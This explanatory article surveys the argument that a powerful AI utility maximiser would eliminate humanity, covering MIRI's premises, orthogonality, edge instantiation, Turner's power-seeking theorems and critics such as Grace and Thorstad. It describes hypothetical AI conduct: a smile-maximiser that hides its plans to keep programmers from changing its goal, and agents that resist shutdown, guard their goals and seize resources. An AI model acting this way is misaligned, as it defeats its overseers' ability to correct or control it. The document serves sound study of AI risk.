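# The argument that a powerful utility maximiser would leave no room for people, and its critics

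## What is the argument, and what is a utility maximiser?

The argument that a powerful utility maximiser would leave no room for people belongs to AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. It concerns machines that are better than people at every kind of planning, science and engineering. Its proponents think such a machine would behave as though it scored every possible future by a fixed rule and worked towards the one with the highest score. They expect the machine to be very good at this, and they think that under most rules the highest-scoring future has no living people in it. Critics dispute each of these steps, and some doubt that real AI systems are machines of this kind.

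Most of the work behind the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very capable AI systems do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the argument's main author, co-founded MIRI. Nate Soares, a former executive director of MIRI, has developed the argument with him, and the two wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

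### Utility functions and the agents that maximise them

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, and it has no particular connection to usefulness or pleasure. In a May 2016 talk at Stanford University, transcribed as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky described utility as "some score on your life" and added that it need not grow in proportion to money.

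Few actions have a certain outcome, so an agent needs a way to compare risky ones. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One example from the same talk is a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of nothing. Suppose someone's utility function gives 0 to nothing, 10 to $1 million and 11 to $5 million, because the first million would change her life and the next four would change it only a little more. The certain million has an expected utility of 10 and the gamble has 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.9, so she does better to take the million, even though the gamble pays $4.5 million on average. If she gave $5 million a utility of 20 instead, the gamble's expected utility would be 18 and she should take it. Neither set of utilities is the correct one, because utilities only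 describe what she prefers.

This literature often uses the term argmax, which means the option in a given set for which some quantity is largest. In the first version of the example, the maximum is 10, which is a score, and the argmax is "take the certain million", which is a choice. A utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The optimum is the reachable outcome that scores highest on a given utility function.

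Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, the slides for the Stanford talk, fitted the whole design of such an agent into two lines. A robot has a set A of available actions. For each action a in that set it calculates E[U | a], the expected utility if it takes a. Then it outputs

argmax (over all a in A) of E[U | a]

This short expression contains nearly everything difficult about building AI. To compute E[U | a], the robot has to predict what each action would lead to, and to find the argmax, it has to search through all the actions it could take. A designer could replace the utility function U with another without changing the rest of the expression.

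No physical machine could run the line as written on a realistic problem, because there are far too many possible actions to check one by one. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk Soares (2017) gave at Google, therefore uses a looser operation in its place, which he called "sorta-argmax". The program spends some time searching through actions, predicts which ones lead to high scores, and outputs one that does relatively well. It makes the score as large as it can with the time and computing power it has, but it may well miss the best action.

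Sorta-argmax differs from settling for "good enough". People sometimes speak of an AI "satisfying" its utility function, but the function only ranks outcomes by higher and lower scores, and no score counts as satisfying it. An agent that stops at good enough needs an extra rule, a threshold above which it stops looking. Economists call such an agent a satisficer.

Suppose a machine has three plans, which score 60, 95 and 96, and the last involves cutting off the neighbours' electricity, which its utility function does not take into account. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 may stop at the second plan. A sorta-argmax agent may stop there too, but only if it runs out of time. On a faster computer, it finds the plan worth 96 and carries it out for one extra point, while the satisficer still has no reason to keep searching. The satisficer could take the plan worth 96 if it found that one first,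 so being less driven towards extremes than a maximiser does not make it safe. In MIRI's transcript of the Google talk, Soares drew a similar contrast. Someone who gives a machine a small job, such as filling a cauldron with water, wants it to "not try too hard", but an instruction to make the expected score as large as possible contains no such limit.

### The three premises

With these terms in hand, the argument fits into three premises and a conclusion:

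1. **Maximising.** A sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximises some utility function.
2. **Success.** The more capable it is, the more reliably the world ends up scoring high on that function.
3. **The optimum.** For most utility functions an AI might have, the optimum does not keep humans alive.

Conclusion: a sufficiently capable AI will probably bring about a world without living humans.

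Premise 1 is about behaviour, so an AI could meet it without containing an explicit utility function, as long as its choices fit one. In MIRI's transcript of the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes waste money or other resources, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will have stopped doing so. Premise 1 raises three questions: whether the mathematics supports that inference, whether the training of present-day AI produces such agents, and whether engineers could build a powerful AI that does not maximise anything. Researchers can partly answer the second by measuring how current models behave.

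The usual support for premise 2 is a comparison with superhuman chess programs, which reliably beat people with moves that people cannot foresee. The strength of the premise depends on how closely the rest of the world resembles chess. Premise 3 depends on which outcome scores highest for an ordinary goal, and on whether an AI pursuing that outcome would take the land, energy and materials that people need to live.

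Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Premise 2 implies only that the world will score high, while premise 3 describes the world that scores highest. Suppose the best possible world without people scores 100 on some AI's utility function and the best world with people scores 99.9999. An AI that achieves any score above 99.99 has done extremely well by that measure, and everyone may still be alive. A defender of the argument must add a premise, such as that the AI gets so close to the optimum that a difference of 0.0001 is enough to rule out worlds with people, or that worlds with people score much lower than the best worlds without them.

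People dispute how large the difference would be. In the comments under the online post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant calls the extra speed that an AI could gain by harvesting the biosphere for energy "a rounding error" beside other considerations. A strict maximiser would still have a reason to act on so small a gain, because it chooses the option with the highest score, however narrow the margin. A satisficer need not have such a reason, and an agent whose utility function gave even slight weight to human survival would not. So the argument depends a good deal on how literally one takes "maximise" in premise 1.

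### "Need not" and "will not"

People on both sides of the debate often conflate two conclusions. The first is that the optimum need not support human life. This is close to a point of logic, because it takes only one example of a utility function whose best outcome has no people in it. A function that counts only paperclips is such an example, since people add nothing to its score and are made of matter that could become paperclips. The second conclusion is that the optimum will not support human life, meaning that the AI some company eventually builds will have a utility function of this kind and will act on it until nobody is left. This is a forecast, and it requires evidence about how AI systems acquire their goals.

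MIRI's *The Problem*, a later and more general statement of the institute's position, makes both kinds of claim. The claim about possibility is that most of the states of the world that a superintelligent AI could try to produce are incompatible with human life. The prediction comes from MIRI's research leadership, which puts the likelihood of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. *The Problem* connects the two by comparing the situation to a lottery in which most tickets lose, so not knowing which ticket humanity will draw is no reason for optimism.

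That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that ignorance of an AI's goals makes a good outcome as likely as a bad one. But unlike a lottery, developers do not pick goals at random. They train their systems towards particular behaviour and discard the versions that behave badly. The forecast therefore also depends on the claim, which MIRI defends at length, that present training methods shape an AI's outward behaviour but cannot reliably give it the goal its developers intended. A reader can accept "need not" and still reject "will not" if they think that most possible goals would turn out badly but that training strongly influences which goal an AI gets.

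### Orthogonality

The "need not" claim rests on what Yudkowsky and others call orthogonality, the idea that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal. The term comes from geometry, where moving along one of two perpendicular directions involves no movement along the other. Yudkowsky's slide on it reads: "Any (evaluable) utility function can hook up to high intelligence." The function must be evaluable because an agent that can't work out how a given outcome scores has nothing to search for. Yudkowsky's examples in the talk were a machine that maximises the number of paperclips and one that maximises the amount of diamond, which he defined as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Both goals are easy to state and evaluate, but pointless by human standards.

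In the argmax formula, better prediction and faster search improve the machine's choices without changing U. A common objection is that a machine clever enough to pursue a silly goal well would also see that the goal is silly and drop it. Soares answers, in MIRI's transcript, that a programmer could deliberately build a machine that abandons its goal once it becomes smart enough, but could equally build one that does not. A person told to keep looking for better ways to fill a cauldron would get bored, but a search program would not unless somebody programmed it to.

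Orthogonality is a claim about which goals a machine could have, not about how likely people are to build a machine with any particular goal.

A sceptic can therefore accept orthogonality without conceding much. The economist Bryan Caplan had listed unfriendly AI among the disasters he thought unlikely, and in March 2016 Yudkowsky (2016) gave him a list of statements and asked which he denied. The first was orthogonality, which Yudkowsky described in part as the claim that AIs are "not automatically nice". Caplan (2016) agreed with that part but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure about. He could agree and still think disaster unlikely, because careful designers might usually produce nice AIs even if niceness isn't automatic.

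### Other statements of the argument

The list that Yudkowsky sent to Caplan is one of several versions of the argument, which differ in their assumptions and in the strength of their conclusions. Soares's Google talk had four propositions: goals and capabilities are orthogonal (independent of each other); most goals, if a system pursues them hard enough, give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off; general-purpose AI is likely to improve fast and by a large margin; and aligning such systems with human interests looks difficult. (Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its makers intend.) Soares concluded in 2017 that the problem was critically important, but said that the propositions "don't mean that we're screwed". *The Problem* reaches a much stronger conclusion from similar premises, with its figure of more than 90%.

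When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical source that laid the case out as premises and a conclusion, a member of MIRI's staff answered with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, and published it without waiting for colleagues to endorse it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the version in question is "STEM-level", able to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. The argument has five premises, which run in substance as follows:

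- Without breakthroughs in alignment, such an AGI will want to kill all humans if it can, provided that it understands its situation and does not value human survival as an end in itself.
- Without such breakthroughs, it will not value human survival as an end in itself.
- Without breakthroughs in alignment or in global coordination, developers will soon scale these systems up to the point where they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
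- If all of this holds, and if it is very likely that no breakthrough of either kind comes before the invention of STEM-level AGI, then early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
- It is very likely that no such breakthrough comes in time.

The conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans, where "early" usually means within five years of its invention. Much of the five-premise argument has no counterpart in the three-premise one, which doesn't cover whether anyone will build the machine, how soon, or what governments might do about it. The five premises don't mention a utility function or an optimum, and require only "goals" in a weak sense. *An artificially structured argument* counts a system as having goals if it steers towards outcomes at all, even if it has several goals at once, its goals drift over time, or no separate component stores them.

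Refuting premise 1 would therefore not refute everything that MIRI believes. It would weaken MIRI's case somewhat, because the argument about wasted resources that supports premise 1 is also one of the reasons given for expecting even this weak sort of goal. The post also says that the deductive form is a device for organising discussion, and that the real reason people at MIRI expect disaster is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence".

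AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a catalogue of objections to the general case for extinction risk, warns that "goal-directedness" may mean different things at different steps of an argument. Strict utility maximisation, which means always doing what maximises a particular function given one's beliefs, does seem to lead quickly to an interest in controlling everything. The goal-directedness that makes an AI product useful to a customer may be looser and have no such tendency. An argument that starts from the loose sense has an easier first step, but it must explain separately why the outcome would be so extreme. The maximiser version can explain the extreme outcome, because the agent takes whatever scores highest, but it must first show that capable AI systems will be maximisers in the strict sense.

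## Why might the best outcome for a goal leave no room for people?

The maximiser version of the argument predicts human extinction only if the highest-scoring outcome has no living people in it (premise 3). That premise is easy to accept for a machine that counts only paperclips. It is much less obvious when the goal is a small household job, as in MIRI's standard example, because such a job seems to require nothing from anyone once the machine has finished it.

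### Filling a cauldron

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until it floods the workshop. Yudkowsky used the scene in his Stanford talk. He imagined a robot whose utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and asked what could go wrong with such a modest goal. He admitted that a cartoon isn't evidence about AI, but he thought a flood was a plausible result of this function.

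One reason is that the robot's utility function omits nearly everything else that people value. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a set of slides adapted from Yudkowsky's talk, Soares compares a robot's function with a human's. Both give 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, but the human's also adds −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more". If the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, the omissions do no harm, because both functions rank a full cauldron first. They begin to matter when the robot has more options. Filling the cauldron and flooding the workshop scores 1 on the robot's function and −9 on the human's. If the flood drowns someone, the human's score falls to about −1,000,000, while the robot's is still 1.

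The omissions alone give the robot no reason to flood anything, since stopping at the brim also scores 1. But the robot can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full, because the cauldron might have a leak or the robot's sensor might be faulty. In practice, it maximises the probability of a full cauldron, and a 99.99% chance has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance. If it has time and water to spare, it can always raise the chance a little further, so it has a reason to keep adding water.

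Suppose that after the first filling there is a 0.1 chance that the cauldron is not properly full, and that each extra bucket halves this chance. After n extra buckets,

expected utility = 1 − 0.1 × (1/2)ⁿ

The nth extra bucket adds 0.1 × (1/2)ⁿ of utility, which shrinks but never reaches zero, so the robot never stops if pouring subtracts no utility. If each bucket also subtracts 0.001, the robot stops after six, because the sixth adds about 0.0016 and the seventh would add only about 0.0008. The chance of failure is then about 0.16%. Even if each bucket subtracted only one millionth, the robot would stop after sixteen.

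So a very small penalty for effort greatly limits how much the robot does, and maximising a probability is endless only when further effort carries no penalty. The difficulty is making the penalty cover every kind of effort. If the robot could also halve the chance of failure by locking everyone out of the workshop, and its function applied a penalty only for buckets, it would lock them out. To rule out every such option, the designer would have to penalise the loss of everything that people would mind losing, which is the problem of omissions again.

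A deadline can also reduce a maximiser's reason to alter the world drastically. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts catalogue of counterarguments, points out that a maximiser has such a reason only if its utility function gives enough weight to the distant future. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their play. A robot whose score depends on whether the cauldron is full at noon today gains nothing from a factory that opens next year, though it might still flood the workshop before noon. Soares calls a goal with limits on space, time and effort a "task". He adds in his slides that the machine's internal search routines would need such limits as well, since an open-ended routine could recreate the problem even in a machine with a limited goal.

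### The smile-maximiser

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would cover the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

He told a longer version in the Stanford talk, as a fable and not as the most likely outcome. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can produce them only by making the people around it happy, so it appears to work well. After an upgrade it can predict subtler effects, and it proposes injecting people with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. The next version plans to alter people's brains so that they produce large amounts of their own opiates, which the penalty does not cover. It can also predict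 that the programmers would change its utility function if they knew of the plan, so it acts to reassure them. Once it can design its own molecular machinery, it turns whatever it can reach into tiny smiling faces.

The faces are tiny because the score rises with the number of faces, and smaller faces use less matter. Halving a face's diameter cuts the matter it needs to an eighth, so the AI can make eight times as many faces from the same amount of matter. The best size is therefore the smallest one that still counts as a face. Yudkowsky calls this edge instantiation, the tendency of strong optimisation to end at an extreme, unintended solution.

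In *Edge instantiation*, a 2016 reference article, Yudkowsky argues that the problem is more systematic than vague instructions. If a machine picked at random from everything that fits the word "smile", it would occasionally surprise its makers. It would surprise them far more often if it picked the highest-scoring item, because that item tends to lie at the edge of the range.

How widely this applies depends on the shape of the utility function. A higher count of smiles, paperclips or dollars is always better, so the maximum is as high as physics allows. A thermostat's score peaks at the temperature its owner chose, in the middle of the range. But if the thermostat were a powerful maximiser, it would try to raise the probability of holding that temperature, and a higher probability is always better, as with the cauldron.

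Yudkowsky doubts that designers can work out in advance which outcome would maximise a utility function. He gives the example of a utility function that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of self-modifying AI, proposed at a conference. Schmidhuber's AI would try to compress the data from its environment as much as possible, on the grounds that science and art both do this. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could score far higher by encrypting long streams of 1s and 0s and then revealing the key than by doing science or art, because the key allows a stream that had looked random to be compressed to almost nothing. He thinks people miss such solutions because they mainly consider options they would like themselves.

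Forbidding bad solutions one at a time is not enough either. When the programmers in the fable penalise heroin, the best remaining plan is the one most like the penalised plan, so the AI turns to the brain's own opiates. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. In *Edge instantiation* he applies it to the cauldron example, where the designer forbids the robot to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The robot stays under the limit by building a few small helpers, which build more helpers and flood the workshop.

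All these cases are invented. They make it plausible that a patch can fail in this way, but they don't show how many patches would fail or how often developers would notice in time. Yudkowsky presents the resistance to patches as a hypothesis and does not claim that the problem is unsolvable.

Hibbard answered that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser of human expressions that is more accurate than a person, and a molecular smiley face will not fool it. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that the training examples do not settle what counts as a smile. If the examples are photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits them as well as a rule that does not. The AI's method of generalising determines which rule it learns, and that may not be the rule Hibbard would choose.

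He also replied that even if the AI's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly, a maximiser could remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and mass-produce copies. Better recognition wouldn't prevent this, because the function counts facial expressions rather than the happy people Hibbard wanted.

### The things a goal leaves out

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, argues that when an optimiser maximises or constrains only some of the variables in a problem, it tends to push the others to extreme values. Yudkowsky applies this to people, arguing that the universe with the most possible paperclips contains no humans, and that a machine that made humans as safe as possible would reduce their freedom to zero.

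This is only a tendency, because a maximiser has no reason to change a variable that has nothing to do with its goal. Someone who optimises a recipe for flavour, for example, has no reason to repaint the kitchen. A maximiser does have a reason to reduce a neglected variable when that variable and the goal depend on the same limited resource, because each reduction then frees more of the resource for the goal.

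Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this into a theorem about a person who has to work through a robot. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with every one of them.
- A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s of the world are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete: once the limit binds, more of one means less of another.
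- Each attribute k has a floor, b_k, below which it cannot fall.
- The robot receives a substitute utility function, called a proxy, which rises with J of the attributes and ignores the others, where J is less than L.
- The robot keeps improving the world by the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score, or raises the score without limit if there is no highest one.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, which would leave room under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy score, so the state could not have been the best one by the proxy's measure.

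This need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad, since the floor of an attribute might be quite tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that, for every level u, the set of possible states that the person rates at u or better is compact, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Then for any u, however low, and any proxy of the kind described, the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of at least one ignored attribute is low enough. The theorem also shows that this guarantee fails if the compactness condition does.

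Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or bad. The usual reason is diminishing returns. If each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses, and the amount added falls towards zero, a trade that was worthwhile at first eventually stops being worthwhile.

Their example is a system that recommends videos and articles. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, so utility is 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. As the system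 raises them, it may pass through the point where all four attributes are at 5 and utility is 20, the maximum. A designer who checked the results then would be very pleased. But the proxy score can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The step from this model to human extinction relies on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that the attributes compete. In its early stage, the smile-maximiser has reason to look after people, because happy people are its only source of smiles. The theorem applies only after it has found a source that doesn't involve them. The second assumption is that the proxy ignores some attributes completely. If a goal gave human survival even a small positive weight, the theorem would no longer guarantee that survival falls to its minimum.

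The proxy in the theorem also never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain steadily by giving the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, each built from the attributes that matter most at the time. This works only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not interfere with the updates. The robot in the fable fails the last condition because it hides its plans to keep its utility function.

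### How much weight would people need?

Suppose an AI whose goal includes people controls 100 units of matter. It can use x units for the rest of its goal and leave h units as human habitat, so x + h = 100, and people need h to be at least 10 to survive. The serious options are then to use all 100 units for the rest of the goal or to leave people exactly 10.

| Utility function | Score with people (x = 90, h = 10) | Score without people (x = 100, h = 0) | Optimum |
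|---|---|---|---|
| x | 90 | 100 | h = 0 |
| x, plus 5 if people survive | 95 | 100 | h = 0 |
| x, plus 11 if people survive | 101 | 100 | h = 10 |
| x up to 80, with nothing for more | 80 | 80 | a tie |

Suppose an AI's utility function gives a bonus of 5 points for keeping people alive, but the 10 units of resources in their habitat would add 10 points if used for its goal. People die even though the utility function values human life. With a bonus of 11, they survive but get exactly 10 units, because an eleventh would lower the AI's score by a point without increasing the bonus. If the AI found a way to keep people technically alive on 3 units, perhaps unconscious and in storage, it would leave them 3. The bonus is open to edge instantiation like any other term in the utility function.

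The last row shows a goal that 80 units satisfy completely. Here the AI has no reason either to take the habitat or to leave it, so even the slightest bonus for human survival would lead it to leave the habitat alone. This assumes the AI is certain that none of its 80 units will fail. If it thinks some might, it has reason to hold more in reserve, just as the cauldron robot pours extra buckets, and the bonus must outweigh the small gain in the probability of meeting the goal.

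The form and weight of the terms in the utility function determine which outcome is best, and the agent's intelligence does not affect this. The figure of 10 units in 100 is arbitrary too, and people might need only a tiny share. So premise 3 holds for goals that give no weight to people, require the resources people need, and can always be better achieved with more. Whether it holds for most of the utility functions an AI might have depends on how often training would produce such goals.

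### Is a slightly wrong goal a disaster?

Grace argues that a developer may not need to get an AI's values exactly right. People differ in their values, and probably would even after long reflection, so human values form a region rather than a point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future under its control should be no worse, on average, than one under the control of some other human. She also describes a larger surrounding region of values that incentives can keep in check, as laws and self-interest restrain most ill-meaning people, though she expects this region to be smaller for more capable beings. Anyone who predicts disaster must therefore show how close an AI's values need to be to human ones, and that training will miss by more than that.

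She also thinks the gap between an AI's values and the ones its developers want might be small. People seem to learn many of their values from examples, as AI systems do, and developers can reduce an AI's errors by giving it more data. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

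Yudkowsky argued that value is "fragile". If an otherwise human set of values lacked boredom, the best future by those values might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that leaving out a whole component is a different kind of mistake from getting every component slightly wrong. She compares it to drawing a face without a nose, which hardly looks like a face, but only a child drawing from memory would make that mistake. AI systems that learn from photographs almost always produce faces with all their features.

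The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* does not decide between them. It concerns attributes that the proxy ignores, so it applies to missing noses but not to noses of slightly the wrong length. The example of the 100 units of matter is more informative. The optimum there is the same for any human-survival bonus above 10, so if the right bonus is 50 and the AI learns 40, the error makes no difference. If the right bonus is 11 and the AI learns 9, everyone dies. Small errors in this example are therefore harmless except near the threshold, where they can be fatal. Grace's objection is strong if the values that training aims at give human survival a large weight, as one would expect, and if the AI learns that weight even roughly.

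As minor extra evidence, Grace says she doesn't know how to describe a utility function that is very close to a human one and still catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case of roughly this kind for reward functions, which score an AI step by step. An agent can wait at a means to its goal or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M but is followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. The mistaken reward function also gives a small reward, about M/20 per step, for being at the means. If M is 1,000 and the agent can reach the goal about once in 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 1 per step on average, while waiting at the means earns 50. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore waits there for ever, although the true reward for waiting is −1 per step.

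The example is artificial, but it shows why it is hard to judge whether an error in an AI's values is small. An error of a twentieth seems small compared with the reward for reaching the goal, but the agent can collect it at every step, so over a long time it outweighs everything else. The importance of an error therefore depends on how much the AI could gain by exploiting it, as well as on how closely the two functions resemble each other.

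Defenders of the argument also reply that the systems in the faces example are not maximising anything when they draw a face. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and developers train it until its images resemble real photographs. Each new face is a sample from what it has learned. A utility maximiser would instead search all its options for the one with the highest learned score. Suppose it has a million options, and the learned scores are accurate for all but ten, whose scores are far too high. A random sample has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of those ten. A maximiser picks one of them every time, because they have the highest scores. For the same reason, searching all possible images for the one that a face-recognition program scores highest can produce a pattern that no person would take for a face.

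Critics object that nobody uses face models this way, and that searching for a maximum need not produce anything strange. The most probable input to a typical face generator is a list of zeros, which it turns into an ordinary face. But the generator can produce only the kinds of image it has learned to make, so this search finds only images close to real faces. An AI that acts by imitating examples of good conduct would be similarly protected, but one that invents new plans and ranks them by a learned score for human approval would not. The more widely it searched, the more likely it would be to find a plan that the score rates wrongly. The reply to Grace therefore depends on premise 1, that a sufficiently capable AI will act as a maximiser.

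## Would a maximiser take what people need to live?

An AI whose goal gives no weight to people endangers them only if it has a use for something they need. A theorem-proving machine might do all its work in one data centre and never use any farmland or river water. The main reason to expect worse is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an AI reason to seek the same means, such as resources and its own survival.

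Yudkowsky explains the idea with air travel. Someone going to Toronto and someone going to Tokyo both start with a ride to the airport, so an observer who knows neither destination can still predict the ride. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar case about AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition, which is that a means is convergent if having it would raise the chance of achieving many different goals in many different situations.

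*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) goes through the usual examples of things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal. A machine that is switched off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so almost any goal gives it a reason to survive. A paperclip maximiser that let someone turn it into a paperclip minimiser would expect fewer paperclips, so it also has a reason to protect its present goal. Money, energy, information and greater intelligence are useful for nearly any goal. Tarsney groups most of these under power, roughly the ability to influence what happens.

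The airport comparison doesn't settle how much an agent would take. A traveller takes one taxi and has no use for the rest of the city's fleet. Most agents would plausibly want some energy, but it is much harder to show that they would want the energy people need to live.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. Their model is a world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, moves to a new state and collects that state's reward. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy maximises the total discounted reward.

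The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a simplified version of the model and its two main theorems. It defines the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s) is the total an optimal policy would collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the part the agent can still affect. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

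The theorems compare a larger region of the world with a smaller one. The larger region contains a copy of the smaller if, once the states have suitable new labels, every pattern of visits available in the smaller region is also available in the larger. In that case:

- For most rewards, a state that opens onto the larger region has at least as much power as a state that opens onto the smaller one.
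- If the agent can enter each region only by one particular action, then for most rewards the action that leads to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal.

"Most" here means that if we take any view about which rewards the agent might have, and shuffle those rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger region as favour the smaller one.

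For example, suppose an agent can commit, which takes it to end state A, or wait, which takes it to a junction where it can choose end state B, C or D. It cares only about the end state, not the route or the time it takes. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so committing is optimal in those 6 cases and waiting is optimal in the other 18.

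The same proportion holds for random rewards. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. So

P(waiting is optimal) = P(the highest reward is on B, C or D) = 3/4

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. If the junction led to 99 end states instead of three, waiting would be optimal with probability 99/100.

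The power formula gives a related comparison. Suppose the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent stays in its end state forever. State A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

Turner and colleagues apply this to switching a machine off. In their model, shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, like A, while staying on leads to many other states. An optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown for most rewards, even without a special penalty for being off. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for agents that value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

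The 3/4 in the example is a share of possible reward functions, which may differ from the share of real machines that would wait. Suppose developers train a machine towards A, and 95 out of 100 training runs produce a machine that values A most. Waiting is then optimal for only 5 of the 100 machines, however many states the junction leads to.

### Is that enough for a catastrophe?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek permanent control over everyone else. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even people who chase money and influence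 rarely seek that kind of control. Thorstad argues that neither the informal argument nor the theorems establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

The informal argument starts from misalignment. Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that loss.

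Thorstad doubts that the known failures of training point to anything so severe. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. These were very simple systems. Language models have read about nearly everything people care about, and Thorstad thinks they are much less likely to misunderstand a goal so badly. He tested this with an example from Russell, who imagined a superintelligence that cures cancer as fast as possible by giving every living person tumours to experiment on. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

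That test shows that the model understands the objection to the plan. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable AI would do with real power, because a chatbot gives up nothing by refusing a hypothetical request. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly argues that predicting how a caring person would sound is little evidence of caring. Another replies that developers train language models further after they have learned to predict text, which makes the models favour some kinds of text over others. This commenter adds that a model that already understands human values is less likely to misread the training examples, so developers should find it easier to train in the values they want. This seems a fair reply to the worry that a model would misunderstand human values, but it doesn't answer the worry that a model could understand them and still end up with different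 ones.

A defender of the argument can also use the bank example in its favour. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because his other values count against robbing it. Only the risk of failure would deter an agent without those values, and premise 3 concerns agents that give people no weight at all. But the example does show that the usefulness of power is not enough to establish the danger. The defender still has to argue that training will produce agents without such values.

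One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they concern a different kind of power. Turner and colleagues count an agent as more powerful when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales or help humanity would seek power in this sense too, and the theorems don't imply that its goals require anyone else to lose control. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

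This is right about the theorems, but the maximiser argument takes its account of goals from premise 3, not from them. The theorems would only need to show that an agent with such a goal will usually resist being switched off. Thorstad agrees that resistance to shutdown is important to the wider argument, but says it matters only after an agent has a reason to disempower people.

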